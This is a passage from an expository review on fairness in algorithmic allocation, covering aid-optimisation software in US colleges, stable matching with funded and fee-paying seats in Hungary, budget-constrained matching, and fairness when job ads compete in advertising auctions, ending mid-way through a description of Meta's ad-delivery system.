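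*Evaluating the Impact of Entrance Awards on Yield Rates Using Machine Learning* (Ondrus and De, 2025) uses prediction to evaluate an award, not to set it. The Northern Alberta Institute of Technology, a Canadian polytechnic, began offering C$1,000 to every domestic business applicant with a high-school average of at least 70 per cent. A model trained on earlier years, and corrected for its past errors, predicted that 71 per cent of the 119 recipients would enrol. Instead, 92 per cent did, or 17 to 32 more students than expected. Applicants without an award enrolled at about the predicted rate, which gives the method some support, although the awards were not assigned at random.

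About 109 recipients enrolled, so the polytechnic paid roughly C$3,400 to C$6,400 for each additional student. Most of the money went to people who would have come anyway. An optimisation program could reduce that waste, but it would do so by offering less to students who had already decided to enrol.

### A simulation with need-based aid

Phan, Wright and Decent, in *Optimizing Financial Aid Allocation to Improve Access and Affordability to Higher Education* (2022), optimised merit and need awards together. They used data on 7,564 students admitted to the University of Memphis in 2020 who had filed the federal aid form, 2,340 of whom enrolled. Their program starts from the university's existing awards and makes small changes, keeping those that improve a weighted sum of goals. Early on, it also accepts some changes that lower this sum, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre plan.

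All the results are simulated. One goal was to reduce *unmet need*, which is the money a student still lacks after the expected family contribution, federal grants and the university's own awards. The table shows predicted changes relative to the university's actual results.

| Goals | Enrolment | Net revenue | Aid budget | Average unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment only | +32% | +29% | +48% | +$3,320 |
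| Enrolment and unmet need | +17% | −26% | +191% | −$403 |
| Enrolment, unmet need and revenue | +8.3% | +6.9% | +16% | +$825 |

Average unmet need rises when more poor students enrol, even if nobody's award has changed, so the rise does not mean that each student would pay more. But many of the poor students who enrol would still have to borrow.

Phan and colleagues also found seven plans that changed the aid budget by no more than 7 per cent, all of which moved money from merit awards to need-based aid. One cut merit awards by 18 per cent and raised need-based aid by 181 per cent, leaving the total almost unchanged. These percentages imply that need-based aid would rise from about 9 per cent of the university's awards to about 25 per cent. So optimisation does not always take money away from poorer students, and may give them more at a university that spends very little on need-based aid.

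The main benefit they reported, that "accessibility" would more than double, is less convincing. They defined accessibility as the expected number of enrolled students who receive an award and still have unmet need above a threshold. By that definition, a $100 award to a student who is $15,000 short counts as access.

The model's measured accuracy may also be inflated. It ranked pairs of students correctly 96 per cent of the time, but by far its most important input was "other financing sources", typically loans. Students often arrange loans because they have decided to enrol, so this input partly reflects the decision the model is supposed to predict.

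Little research has appeared since. Tzanoulinou, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cost Reduction in Public Higher Education*, reviewed 21 empirical studies and found only the two by Aulck's and Phan's teams on optimising financial aid. Vendors also publish success stories, which are weaker evidence. Othot, for example, credits its software with 173 additional freshmen at the New Jersey Institute of Technology without a matching rise in scholarship spending.

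### Lower awards and hidden prices

Brookings argues that the software probably reduces the average scholarship, because vendors promise to find the smallest award that will bring a student in. By default, Othot's software minimises aid while keeping enrolment the same. A college that enrols more students with a fixed scholarship fund must lower the average award, although students may still be better off if they would otherwise have paid more elsewhere. The data needed to settle the question are not public.

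Students with the fewest alternatives may lose most when software awards scholarships to maximise enrolment. Someone who could afford only one application fee will probably enrol if admitted, so offering that person money does little to raise enrolment. Such software also counts a student who later drops out in debt the same as one who graduates. One study cited by Brookings found that an extra $1,000 in unsubsidised loans reduced low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5 per cent.

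Individual pricing also makes it hard for families to know what a college will cost. A faculty committee at Cornell, where the published price has reached $92,844, called the system of high prices and high aid "opaque by design", according to The College Investor's *Cornell Wants Admissions To Reward 'Enough' Instead Of 'The Best'* (2026). The economist Phil Levine has warned for years that high published prices discourage poorer students from applying to colleges they could probably afford with aid (Sanchez, 2026, *Free Tuition Deals Most Effective as Marketing Strategies, Research Shows*). An optimisation program cannot correct for this, because people who never applied are not in its data.

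Colleges say that the software stretches limited scholarship money, and that tuition from students like Ben pays for other students' aid. Offering $5,000 each to four students like Ben raises the tuition the college can expect from them by $22,000, which could cover the $20,000 Ana lacks if teaching costs are ignored. But the college has to decide to spend the gain on her. A program set only to maximise enrolment would spend it on four more students like Ben, if there were any. The gain also shrinks if rival colleges raise their offers too, the kind of bidding war that MIT said the Overlap agreement prevented.

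### Wealth in American law

Federal civil-rights law does not generally prohibit colleges from treating applicants differently because of wealth. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes, and other statutes cover sex, disability and age. The Constitution's equal protection guarantee applies to public colleges, but in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), a case about unequal school funding in Texas, the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the special protection it gives race. A public college therefore usually needs only a rational reason for a distinction based on wealth, and a limited budget would normally be enough. The law also permits distinctions that favour the poor, such as those used to award federal Pell grants.

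A student might instead argue that an aid formula has a *disparate impact*, meaning that it does not mention race but harms one racial group more than others. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals cannot sue on this ground under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make such enforcement a low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI regulations. The Education Department has separate regulations, which the Justice Department's rule did not change. At the start of 2026, a student therefore had little chance of challenging an aid formula under Title VI without evidence of intentional discrimination.

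Antitrust law may be a bigger threat to the vendors. In October 2025 the chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees wrote to ask the consulting firms EAB and Ruffalo Noel Levitz, and three other companies, about their pricing algorithms. Grassley, Jordan and colleagues (2025) argued in the letter to EAB that colleges are probably breaking the law if they agree to use a common pricing formula, or knowingly do so through another company. According to PYMNTS, EAB says it uses up to 200 variables and data from more than 350 clients.

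This theory requires some coordination between competitors, so it would not stop a university from optimising awards on its own data, as Aulck's university did. The Century Foundation's *Lowering College Costs Requires More Federal Investment, Not Less* warns that using antitrust law to reform college pricing while cutting federal support could reduce access for lower- and middle-income families.

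### Disclosure and audits

Brookings recommends that colleges keep these programs out of need-based aid, because such aid should not depend on how easily a student can be persuaded. For merit awards, it wants colleges to document their goals and data, check the effect on graduation, and publish the main results of bias audits. It also suggests that states require public universities to disclose how they use the software. Tzanoulinou and colleagues propose reserving verified savings from AI for purposes such as need-based aid.

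Congress is still gathering information. In September 2026 the House education committee asked the Government Accountability Office how widely colleges use AI to select students for admission and scholarships, and how they check that it treats applicants impartially (Mitchell 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*). The reintroduced College Transparency Act would have federal statisticians analyse costs, aid and completion rates (California Insider, *Lawmakers Push to End Discriminatory College Pricing*). Such data could show what different groups of students pay, but not how a program calculated any particular award.

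An audit that looked only at the awards could miss the problem. If Ana and Ben are equally qualified and each receive $5,000, Ana is still $15,000 short, while Ben could have paid in full without the award. A better audit would compare unmet need among admitted students with similar academic records. The college could also set some awards at random and compare enrolment to see whether the awards affect students' decisions to enrol.

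A college could also add a rule to the program that students without need get no money while an equally qualified student is still short of money. With $10,000 to offer, this would reduce expected enrolment from 0.70 to 0.50, a price of fairness of 1.4, and Ana would still lack $10,000. With $20,000, the rule would not reduce expected enrolment if Ana and Ben were the only students, because the program would choose Ana anyway.

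## State-funded and fee-paying seats in national admissions systems

In Hungary, the same university course can have both free and fee-paying places. Each applicant sends one ranked list to a national clearinghouse, which assigns everyone at once. Each entry names a course and whether the place is free or fee-paying. For economics, an applicant might rank a free place in Debrecen first, a free place in Budapest second and a fee-paying place in Debrecen third. The lists therefore show how much cost matters to each applicant, which American colleges have to estimate with software.

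University in Hungary was once free for everyone, but the government later capped the number of free places and let courses also admit paying students. Biró, Hassidim and colleagues (2022), in *The Large Core of College Admission Markets*, say applicants face similar choices in Turkey, Australia, Israel, Ukraine and Russia. Turkey's foundation universities, for example, waive 25, 50 or 100 per cent of tuition depending on exam scores, as Huang (2026) notes in *College Admissions with Scholarship*.

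### Deferred acceptance

Since 1997 the Hungarian clearinghouse has used variants of *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962. When students do the applying, it works like this:

1. Every student applies to the first entry on their list.
2. Each college provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
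3. Every student who has just received a rejection applies to the next entry on their list.
4. Each college compares the new applicants with the ones it was keeping, keeps the best of them all, and rejects the others.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no college rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Because early acceptances are provisional, a student rejected by their first choice can still compete for their second on the same footing as people who ranked it first. Nobody can gain by submitting a dishonest list. In 2007 Hungary used the version in which courses make the offers and students keep the best one. Some students can gain by misreporting under that version, but Biró and colleagues calculated that only 8 of 108,854 applicants could have done so.

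The result is *stable*, meaning no student and college would both prefer each other to what they have. Stability is also a kind of fairness, because if a student doesn't get into a course she wanted, everyone the course admitted ranks above her.

When money plays no part, policymakers can change little by choosing a different stable assignment. Alvin Roth proved in the 1980s that every stable assignment fills the same positions. This disappointed people who had hoped a different algorithm would send more young doctors to rural hospitals.

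### Adding financial terms

An assignment is a set of triples (s, c, t), where s is a student, c is a college and t is the financial terms (1 for state-funded, 0 for fee-paying). Each student appears in at most one triple. College c has a fixed number of state-funded seats, q¹, and a fixed number of fee-paying seats, q⁰.

Students rank the triples that involve them, and colleges rank students. The model assumes that a college would rather fill a seat than leave it empty, prefers a higher-ranked student on any given terms, and cares more about which students are in the class than about which of them have the funding.

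An assignment is stable if no student would rather give up their place, no college has more students than seats, and no college can get a class it prefers by making new offers of seats and funding terms that all the students concerned would accept. So nobody loses a place at a college to a lower-ranked applicant admitted on the same terms. Hungarian applicants can check this against published cutoffs. Biró (2025), in a summary also titled *The Large Core of College Admission Markets*, explains that the clearinghouse publishes the lowest admitted score for each course and way of paying.

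The phrase "on the same terms" greatly limits this guarantee. Suppose a course has a cutoff of 80 points for free seats and 60 for fee-paying seats. An applicant with 75 points who cannot pay is rejected, while one with 65 points who can pay gets in. The assignment is still stable, because the rejected applicant did not want the fee-paying seat. But if academic qualification is the outcome metric, this result violates individual fairness, since the less qualified applicant has the better chance of attending. Fee-paying seats also work much like a quota for payers, except that the college may leave them empty.

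Funding is *merit-based* if no student envies the financial terms of a lower-ranked student at the same college. Stability alone does not require this, so a stable assignment may give the free seat to the weaker of two students at a college. Biró and colleagues proved that deferred acceptance always produces merit-based funding, and that all stable assignments with merit-based funding admit the same students.

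### A seat that stays empty

Biró and colleagues give the example of a college with one free seat and one fee-paying seat. Two students apply, and Rita, who is rich, has the higher score. She would like the free seat but would pay for the other. Paul, who is poor, can attend only for free.

Under deferred acceptance, Rita and Paul both apply for the free seat. The college keeps Rita and rejects Paul. He has nothing else on his list, so he gets no place, and the fee-paying seat stays empty.

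The college could instead admit Rita only if she pays and give Paul the free seat. This assignment is also stable. Rita would rather have the free seat, but the college won't give it to her because it would then lose Paul. The two students therefore prefer different stable assignments.

Moving funding to poorer students can also reduce the number of places. A second example adds another college, with a single free seat, and a third student, Gina, whom both colleges rank below Rita and Paul. Gina, like Rita, wants only the first college and would pay if necessary. Paul prefers a free seat at the first college but would also accept the free seat at the second.

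Rita, Paul and Gina all apply for the first college's free seat, and Rita gets it. Paul then takes the free seat at the second college and Gina takes the fee-paying seat at the first, so merit-based funding gives everyone a place. If the first college instead makes Rita pay, Paul takes its free seat, the second college's seat stays empty, and Gina has no place. This outcome suits the first college because it now has the two strongest students.

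### Estimates for Hungary

To find out which effect is larger in practice, Biró and colleagues first ran ordinary deferred acceptance on the lists and scores from Hungary's 2007 admissions. It placed 84,130 of the 108,854 applicants and filled nearly all of the roughly 48,700 free seats, but only 35,405 of about 63,000 fee-paying ones.

They then ran a *preference flip algorithm*, which does to many students what the college did to Rita. It finds students who rank the free version of a course immediately above the fee-paying version and would therefore attend that course either way. It swaps the two entries, so that these students apply for the fee-paying seat first, and runs deferred acceptance on the new lists. If the result might not be stable under the original lists, it undoes some of the swaps and tries again.

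The new assignment placed 85,688 applicants, an increase of 1,558 or 1.9 per cent. Almost all the increase came from filling fee-paying seats that had been empty.

| Change from merit-based funding | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Gained a place after having none | 2,121 |
| Moved to a course they preferred | 2,282 |
| Kept their course on better terms | 395 |
| Kept their course on worse terms | 3,023 |
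| Moved to a course they liked less | 674 |
| Lost their place altogether | 563 |

The 4,798 winners were poorer on average than the 4,260 losers. They came from towns and villages with lower incomes, and fewer of them lived in Budapest. Their school grades were slightly lower, averaging 3.5 on a five-point scale compared with 3.7. Courses outside the capital received 71 per cent of the additional students because popular courses in Budapest were already full.

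These figures probably understate what other stable assignments could achieve. Finding the largest stable assignment is computationally intractable in general, and Biró and colleagues proved that it is also intractable to guarantee even 94 per cent of the maximum. Their simulation of ordinary deferred acceptance also filled more fee-paying seats than the real clearinghouse had, which placed 2,567 more people and left less room for improvement. But the estimates assume that applicants would submit the same lists if they knew they could lose their funding by being willing to pay.

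### Why differences in price sensitivity matter

About half the applicants (51.4 per cent) listed only free seats. Another 15.5 per cent listed the free and fee-paying versions of at least one course consecutively. Money mattered more to applicants the state classed as disadvantaged, which in 2007 meant a household income below about $1,500 per person a year. Of these, 79.4 per cent listed only free seats, compared with 50.0 per cent of other applicants.

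The gain comes from having both applicants who see the state-funded and fee-paying versions of a course as close substitutes and applicants who do not. If every student saw the two versions as nearly interchangeable, an empty fee-paying seat would mean that nobody without a place wanted the course, so taking funding away from a student already on it would free a seat that attracted no one new. Biró and colleagues proved that in this case all stable assignments admit the same students. If no student saw the two versions as close substitutes, a college that withdrew someone's funding would usually lose that student to another course. Biró and colleagues also proved that in large markets of this kind, nearly everyone has the same assignment in every stable outcome.

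Data from Israel's match for master's programmes in psychology fit the theory. An overwhelming majority of applicants were insensitive to funding, and the algorithm did not increase the number admitted.

### Applicants who do not ask for funding

An eligible Hungarian applicant has no reason to list only the fee-paying version of a course that also has free seats. The application fee depends on how many courses she lists, not how many versions of each, so adding the free version costs nothing. Being rejected for a free seat doesn't change her chance of getting a fee-paying one.

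Some applicants seem to miss out on funding because of how they rank their options. Biró and colleagues mention that a small fraction submit unusual preferences, citing a 2018 paper by Shorrer and Sóvágó on "obvious mistakes" in college admissions. Schlegel (2018) reports in *Equivalent Choice Functions and Stable Mechanisms* that some participants in the Israeli psychology match ranked a programme without a stipend above the same programme with one. Schlegel thinks they probably misunderstood how to fill in the list, since it is hard to see why they would turn down the money.

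Such mistakes are hard to count from the lists alone. In Hungary, 18.5 per cent of applicants listed only fee-paying seats, but 666 of the 2,289 courses had no free seats, and people who already had a degree could not get state funding. Someone who ranks the fee-paying version of a course first by mistake has in effect applied the preference flip to herself. She pays for a place she might have had for free, and the free seat goes to someone with a lower score. A clearinghouse could easily prevent this by asking eligible applicants to confirm any list that leaves out the free version of a listed course or ranks it below the fee-paying version.

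### A budget instead of fixed seats

A free seat goes to one student. A college with a sum of money for stipends has harder choices, because one large stipend may cost as much as two small ones. When colleges have stipend budgets, there may be no stable assignment.

Kawase and Iwasaki (2017), in *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings with Budget Constraints*, give an example with hospitals that pay doctors, which works equally well for colleges. East College has 10 units of money and offers 9 to Nora, 6 to Omar and 4 to Pia. West College has 6 units and offers 6 to Omar and 4 to Pia. Omar prefers East and Pia prefers West. To keep things simple, each college values a student at exactly the stipend it offers. Suppose East starts with Nora and West with Omar:

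1. Pia has no place. East can replace Nora, who is worth 9 to it, with Omar and Pia, who are worth 10 together and cost exactly 10. Both of them agree.
2. West now has no students, so Pia leaves East for West, which she prefers.
3. East has only Omar left, who is worth 6, and replaces him with Nora.
4. Omar goes to West, which drops Pia to make room for him. This is where they started.

Every other assignment also gives somebody a reason to leave or to make a new deal, because East wants Pia only if Omar comes too. With fixed seats, a college never has to reconsider an applicant it has rejected, since later applicants can only make the competition stronger, but with a budget, Omar's arrival can make Pia worth admitting after East has turned her away. Even determining whether a stable assignment exists is computationally hard.

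One response is to weaken the stability requirement. *Stability and incentives for college admissions with budget constraints* (Abizada 2016) considers only deals between a college and one student at a time. Assigning Nora to East and Omar to West would then count as *pairwise stable*, because East can improve on Nora only by admitting two new students at once. Abizada proved that a pairwise stable assignment always exists and gave a procedure that finds one and under which students cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. But no procedure with this property can always avoid choosing a pairwise stable assignment when another would be better for some people and worse for no one. The weaker standard also does not help Pia, whom East would gladly admit along with Omar.

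### Limited overspending

Kawase and Iwasaki keep the stronger standard but let colleges exceed their budgets. In their main procedure, students apply as in deferred acceptance, and each college ranks its applicants by how much it values them per unit of stipend. It accepts them in that order until its spending reaches or exceeds its budget. Only the last student accepted can push it over, so the excess is always less than the largest stipend the college offers.

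In the example, East accepts both Nora and Omar for a total of 15 units, and West accepts Pia for 4. All three get their first choice, and East overspends by 5. The result would be stable if East's budget were the 15 units it spent.

In general, no procedure can guarantee much less overspending than this. Kawase and Iwasaki constructed cases in which no stable assignment exists even if every college's budget grows by nearly the amount of its largest stipend. For colleges that value students in proportion to their stipends, as East and West do, they found that another version of the procedure keeps spending within 150 per cent of the budget, which helps when one stipend could use up most of the money.

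Students can sometimes gain by lying under the main procedure. In a safer version, each college accepts up to a fixed number of students, equal to its budget divided by its smallest stipend and rounded up, but this can be very expensive. If a college has $100,000 and offers stipends from $1,000 to $10,000, it may accept 100 students and spend up to $1 million under the safer version. Under the main procedure, it always spends less than $110,000.

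A college that must not overspend can run the main procedure with a smaller budget. The college in this example could enter $90,000 and be sure of spending less than $100,000. The assignment is then stable for the smaller budget or the amount the college spends, whichever is greater, but the full $100,000 may allow other deals.

Sorting applicants by value per unit of stipend is a problem for fairness because, of two equally able applicants, the one who needs less money comes first. When a college values all its applicants equally, Kawase and Iwasaki can guarantee a stable assignment with no overspending, and students have no reason to lie. The college accepts the applicants who need the least money first. With the fund of 2.125 tuitions from the earlier example of ten students, it would help the five who needed a quarter of tuition and give nothing to the three who needed all of it. Stability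 limits the deals people would want to make, but need can still count against an applicant.

### Recent work on scholarships and budgets

Offering a new scholarship can leave a college with students it ranks lower, as Huang proved in September 2026. Suppose two colleges have one place each, and two students, Ada and Ben, both prefer College 1. College 1 ranks Ben first and College 2 ranks Ada first, so Ben goes to College 1 and Ada to College 2. College 2 then introduces a scholarship. Ben now prefers College 2 but Ada still prefers College 1, so they swap places, and College 2 ends up funding Ben when it would rather have kept Ada.

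Huang showed that the only condition that rules this out for all possible student preferences is that all colleges rank students in the same order. The result assumes that every student is eligible for every scholarship and that colleges award scholarships by merit before filling their other seats. None of the countries Huang discusses has such a common ranking. In Hungary, for example, courses may give different weights to physics.

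The requirement that everyone be eligible matters for need-based aid, since programmes such as Brazil's ProUni limit scholarships by family income. In another of Huang's examples, a college has one place and fills scholarship places first. Only the weaker of two applicants is eligible for a scholarship, so she gets the place. Under Huang's definition, the stronger applicant has no "justified envy", because the two applied on different terms. The same kind of comparison lets money outweigh merit in Hungary and lets eligibility for aid outweigh it here. Both cases raise the question of whether the difference in terms is itself fair.

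In a 2026 paper that Huang cites, Abizada and Dur study budgets that make a college's decisions about different students depend on each other. Schlegel describes an earlier version of their model, in which a student may receive a stipend, only a tuition waiver, or no aid and pay in full. The number of students who pay in full limits how many stipends the college can award. This model is closer to a private college's finances than Hungary's fixed free seats are. For one class of college preferences, Abizada and Dur found a stable procedure under which no student can gain by lying, and Schlegel showed that groups of students cannot gain by lying together either. In a 2026 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Tong considers how a planner who lacks full information should distribute subsidies when budgets constrain a matching market.

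Other new results concern small changes to the number of seats. *Near-Feasible Stable Matchings* (2026) includes an example of academics choosing collaborators, where changing one person's capacity by one makes a stable matching possible. Nguyen and Vohra had already proved that when couples apply to hospitals together, a stable assignment always exists if each hospital's capacity may change by up to two. But *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (2026) shows that finding such an assignment is hard, because a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Kawase and Iwasaki's procedures are fast and cover couples who insist on the same hospital, with at most one extra place per hospital.

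### Merit or more students

When funding is based on merit, applicants can check their results against the published cutoffs, and the match works without anyone disclosing family finances. Applicants can also safely list seats in their true order of preference. If the clearinghouse denied funding to applicants who were willing to pay, they could protect themselves by leaving fee-paying seats off their lists.

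Biró and colleagues suggest using harder evidence instead, such as tax records or the American federal student aid form. This would also be fairer, because willingness to pay is not the same as wealth. In Hungary, 8.3 per cent of disadvantaged applicants ranked the free and fee-paying versions of a course consecutively. Some may have wanted the course badly enough to borrow for it, and the algorithm could take away their funding just as easily as a rich applicant's.

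Without the requirement that funding be based on merit, at least 85,688 students could be placed instead of 84,130, a fairly small increase of about 2%. But about two students lost funding for each additional student placed. This was a serious loss, since tuition for a three-year degree was between $3,280 and $6,560 at the time, although those students kept the course they wanted. The 563 who lost their places have a stronger complaint. The government would also have had to spend more, since it paid colleges for each student whether or not the student paid tuition.

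The poorest applicants benefited, but only slightly. About 290 of the winners, or 6.0 per cent, were officially disadvantaged, compared with 2.5 per cent of the losers. A government that mainly wants to help poor applicants could probably do better by reserving some funding for them, though Biró and colleagues did not estimate how many students that would place. *Need-blind college admissions, financial aid and student loan programs*, an economic analysis of American colleges, finds that need-blind admission raises the total enrolment of poorer students only if colleges can tie aid to need rather than academic ability.

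Biró and colleagues see their results as support for MIT's argument that the Overlap agreement freed money for needy students. In their model, a college that doesn't seek profit still makes richer students pay, because this lets it admit a stronger entering class. Poorer students gain on average. But the model fixes the number of funded seats, so the college cannot keep the money it saves by charging richer students, whereas an American university could.

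## Job advertisements competing for one advertising slot

When a web page has room for one ad, the platform usually sells the slot to the highest bidder. Whether a qualified person sees a job ad therefore depends partly on what other companies would pay to show that person something else, even though those bids have no bearing on the job. Unlike Hungarian applicants, who can see which places are free and which cost money, people browsing the web rarely know what advertisers will pay for their attention.

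### Two advertisers and one slot

Dwork and Ilvento call this the *single-slot problem*. Showing each kind of ad is a separate task with its own task metric. The system may show each person at most one ad. For every task i and every pair of people u and v, their chances of seeing ad i may differ by no more than D_i(u, v), the distance between them under that task's metric. Because the condition applies to each task separately, two people who are equally qualified for a job should be equally likely to see its ad, whatever they plan to buy.

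The obvious way to fill the slot is *task-competitive composition*. Each of two advertisers decides, with some probability, whether to bid for a person, and a tie-breaking rule picks the winner if both bid. Suppose one advertiser sells household goods, the other is an employer, and the household-goods advertiser always wins ties. If the household-goods advertiser bids for person u with probability p_u and the employer does so with probability p′_u, then u sees the job ad with probability (1 − p_u)p′_u.

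Now take two people who are equally qualified for the job, so that a fair employer bids for both with the same probability p′. Their chances of seeing the job ad differ by

(1 − p_u)p′ − (1 − p_v)p′ = p′(p_v − p_u).

The two people are at distance 0 under the job metric, so any difference in their chances of seeing the job advertisement is unfair. Their chances differ whenever the employer ever bids for them and the household-goods advertiser bids for one more often than for the other. The household-goods advertiser can still be fair when it does this, because the two people can differ under its own metric. This proves the simplest case of Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1.

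For example, Maya and Tom are equally qualified, and the employer bids for each with probability 0.8. Maya has just moved house, so the household-goods advertiser bids for her with probability 0.5 and for Tom with probability 0.1. Maya sees the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Tom with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The full theorem shows that, under any tie-breaking rule, some individually fair bids will produce an unfair system if each metric puts at least one pair of people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin when both advertisers bid would only halve the gap between Maya and Tom, to 0.16. Letting the job ad always win would remove the gap, but two people equally interested in household goods would then see those ads at different rates if their job qualifications differed. That unfairness seems much less serious, so a platform could reasonably give job ads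 priority if it were willing to turn down higher bids.

An employer could also exploit the competition between ads. Dwork and Ilvento imagine an employer that wants to hire men for a technical role and expects more women than men to mention teamwork on their résumés. The employer also has a single opening in team management, which it advertises heavily to people who mention teamwork. Many women then see that ad instead of the one for the technical role.

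Something similar happens outside advertising. If a school offers free breakfast and an exam-preparation class at the same hour, hungry students will probably choose breakfast, however well they would do in the class. Dwork and Ilvento's solution is a bagged breakfast that students can take to the class.

### Choosing the task before the bidding

When the conflict can't be removed, Dwork and Ilvento propose *RandomizeThenClassify*. The platform first draws one task at random, with the same odds for everybody, and then only that task's advertiser decides whether to show its ad. If the platform draws the job with probability x, two people's chances of seeing the job ad differ by x times the difference in the employer's chances of bidding on them. That difference was already within the limit, and multiplying it by x can't increase it.

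The platform can do this without changing the advertisers' methods or asking them to share information. But many slots stay empty, because when the advertiser it draws doesn't want the person, the other advertiser gets no turn. The table compares the rules for Maya and Tom, assuming each views the same number of pages.

| Rule | Job ad: Maya | Job ad: Tom | Household ad: Maya | Household ad: Tom | Slots filled |
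|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household ad wins ties | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 86% |
| Coin decides ties | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 86% |
| Job ad wins ties | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 86% |
| Draw each task half the time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 55% |
| Draw the job 90% of the time | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 75% |

If a random draw picks each advertiser half the time, the number of empty slots per thousand page views rises from 140 to 450. The gap between Maya and Tom closes only because Tom sees the job ad less often, while Maya sees it no more often than before. Picking the job ad 90 per cent of the time gives Maya the same chance of seeing it that Tom had at the start, but the household-goods advertiser then loses nine tenths of its views.

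Alternatively, the employer could adjust its own bids. If it always bid for Maya and bid for Tom with probability 5/9, both would see the ad half the time. But to choose these probabilities, it would need to know how often the household-goods advertiser bids for each of them.

Requiring fairness for each ad separately may also be too weak. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2019), in *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions*, point out that small differences can add up. Suppose two people are at distance 0.05 and there are ten ads for well-paid jobs. One person sees each ad with probability 0.08 and the other with probability 0.03. Every ad meets the fairness limit, but the first person has a 0.8 chance of seeing an ad for a well-paid job and the second only 0.3. An advertiser could create such a gap on purpose by posting ten versions of the same ad. Chawla and colleagues therefore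 propose *total variation fairness*, which applies the limit to the chance of seeing any ad in a set, for every possible set.

Auctions can also magnify small differences in bids. If an employer bids $1.00 for each of two people and a rival bids $1.01 for the first and $0.99 for the second, only the second sees the employer's job ad. Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, study auctions that show similar ads to people who attract similar bids from every advertiser. Such an auction adds no unfairness of its own, but it would do little for Maya, because the bids for her and Tom already differ greatly.

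### Why correcting the average for women can leave out mothers

An employer that notices that too few women see its ad might bid more often for women. Dwork and Ilvento warn that this can restore conditional parity, which compares equally qualified people across groups, and still leave out mothers.

Suppose an employer bids for every qualified person with probability 0.6. Forty per cent of the qualified women are new mothers, and household-goods advertisers outbid the employer for them nine times in ten. Nobody outbids the employer for anyone else. Men and other women see the job ad with probability 0.6, but new mothers see it with probability 0.06, which lowers the average for qualified women to 0.384.

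The employer has to bid for women with probability 0.9375 to bring that average back to 0.6. Women without new babies then see the ad with probability 0.94 and new mothers with probability 0.09. The averages for men and women now match, but the gap between new mothers and other women has grown from 0.54 to 0.84.

The employer may not be able to find out that parents are missing its job ad. Hiring records are unlikely to include parental status, and collecting it may be illegal, while the household-goods advertiser can legitimately target new parents. If that advertiser reached fathers as often as mothers, its ads would displace the job ad for equal shares of men and women. A check by gender would then show no problem at any stage, although parents would still miss the job ad.

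### Studies of ad delivery

Computer scientists and economists have documented skewed ad delivery for more than a decade. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that Google's AdSense was more likely to show ads for arrest records with Black-sounding names than with white-sounding ones. In the best-known study of competition, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker examined ads for careers in science and technology. The ads were meant to be gender-neutral, but more of them went to men because women's attention was in greater demand and cost more, according to Corpus and Koenecke (2026), *Into the Unknown*.

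A fixed budget makes this worse. Suppose an employer has $20, and a thousand views cost $5 if the viewers are men and $8 if they are women. A system that buys as many views as possible will spend everything on men and get 4,000. Splitting the money equally buys 2,000 views by men and 1,250 by women. To get equal numbers of views from men and women, the employer must spend about $12.30 on women and $7.70 on men, which buys roughly 1,540 views from each, or 3,080 in total. The price of fairness, which is the ratio of the largest possible total to this one, is 1.3.

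Corpus and Koenecke identify three main causes of unequal ad delivery, and competition is one of them. Another is the platform's prediction of who will find an ad relevant. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues ran paired ads on Facebook to separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from the advertiser's choice of audience. Their bodybuilding ads went to an audience that was more than 80 per cent male. Third, groups may respond to an ad at different rates, in which case even perfect predictions would lead to unequal delivery.

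Theorem 1 is about competition, so the bodybuilding result does not directly illustrate it. A mechanism that dealt only with competing bids would not fix unfair predictions of relevance.

Corpus and Koenecke also worked with a state agency that was advertising a website for small-business owners on Google Search. Women own only 39 per cent of American businesses, and the agency wanted its ads to reach men and women equally. From April to November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male.

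Separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget, would have missed users whose gender Google labels "unknown". These users are more likely to be non-binary, or to be poor, since poorer people tend to leave fewer traces online. Corpus and Koenecke therefore designed a split that also covered unknown users, and the agency ran it in January and February 2025. It reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer demographic targeting would have required. As with the mothers, equalising only between men and women could have excluded people without this showing in either group's average.

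### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, which owns Facebook, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act to decide who would see housing ads (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms*). Meta settled immediately, denying wrongdoing but paying a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed (Reuters, 2022). It also agreed to build a *Variance Reduction System* for housing ads, and later chose to extend it to job and credit ads.

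The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. A group's *eligible share* is its share of all the ad views that people in the advertiser's chosen audience received on Meta over the past 30 days. Its *delivered share* is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is

½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

If men and women each have an eligible share of 0.5, but men account for 40 per cent of the ad's views and women for 60 per cent, the variance is 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience. Meta calculates the variance separately for gender, which users report, and for race, which it estimates from surnames and zip codes.

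Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how the system changes delivery. Meta ranks competing ads by

bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score,

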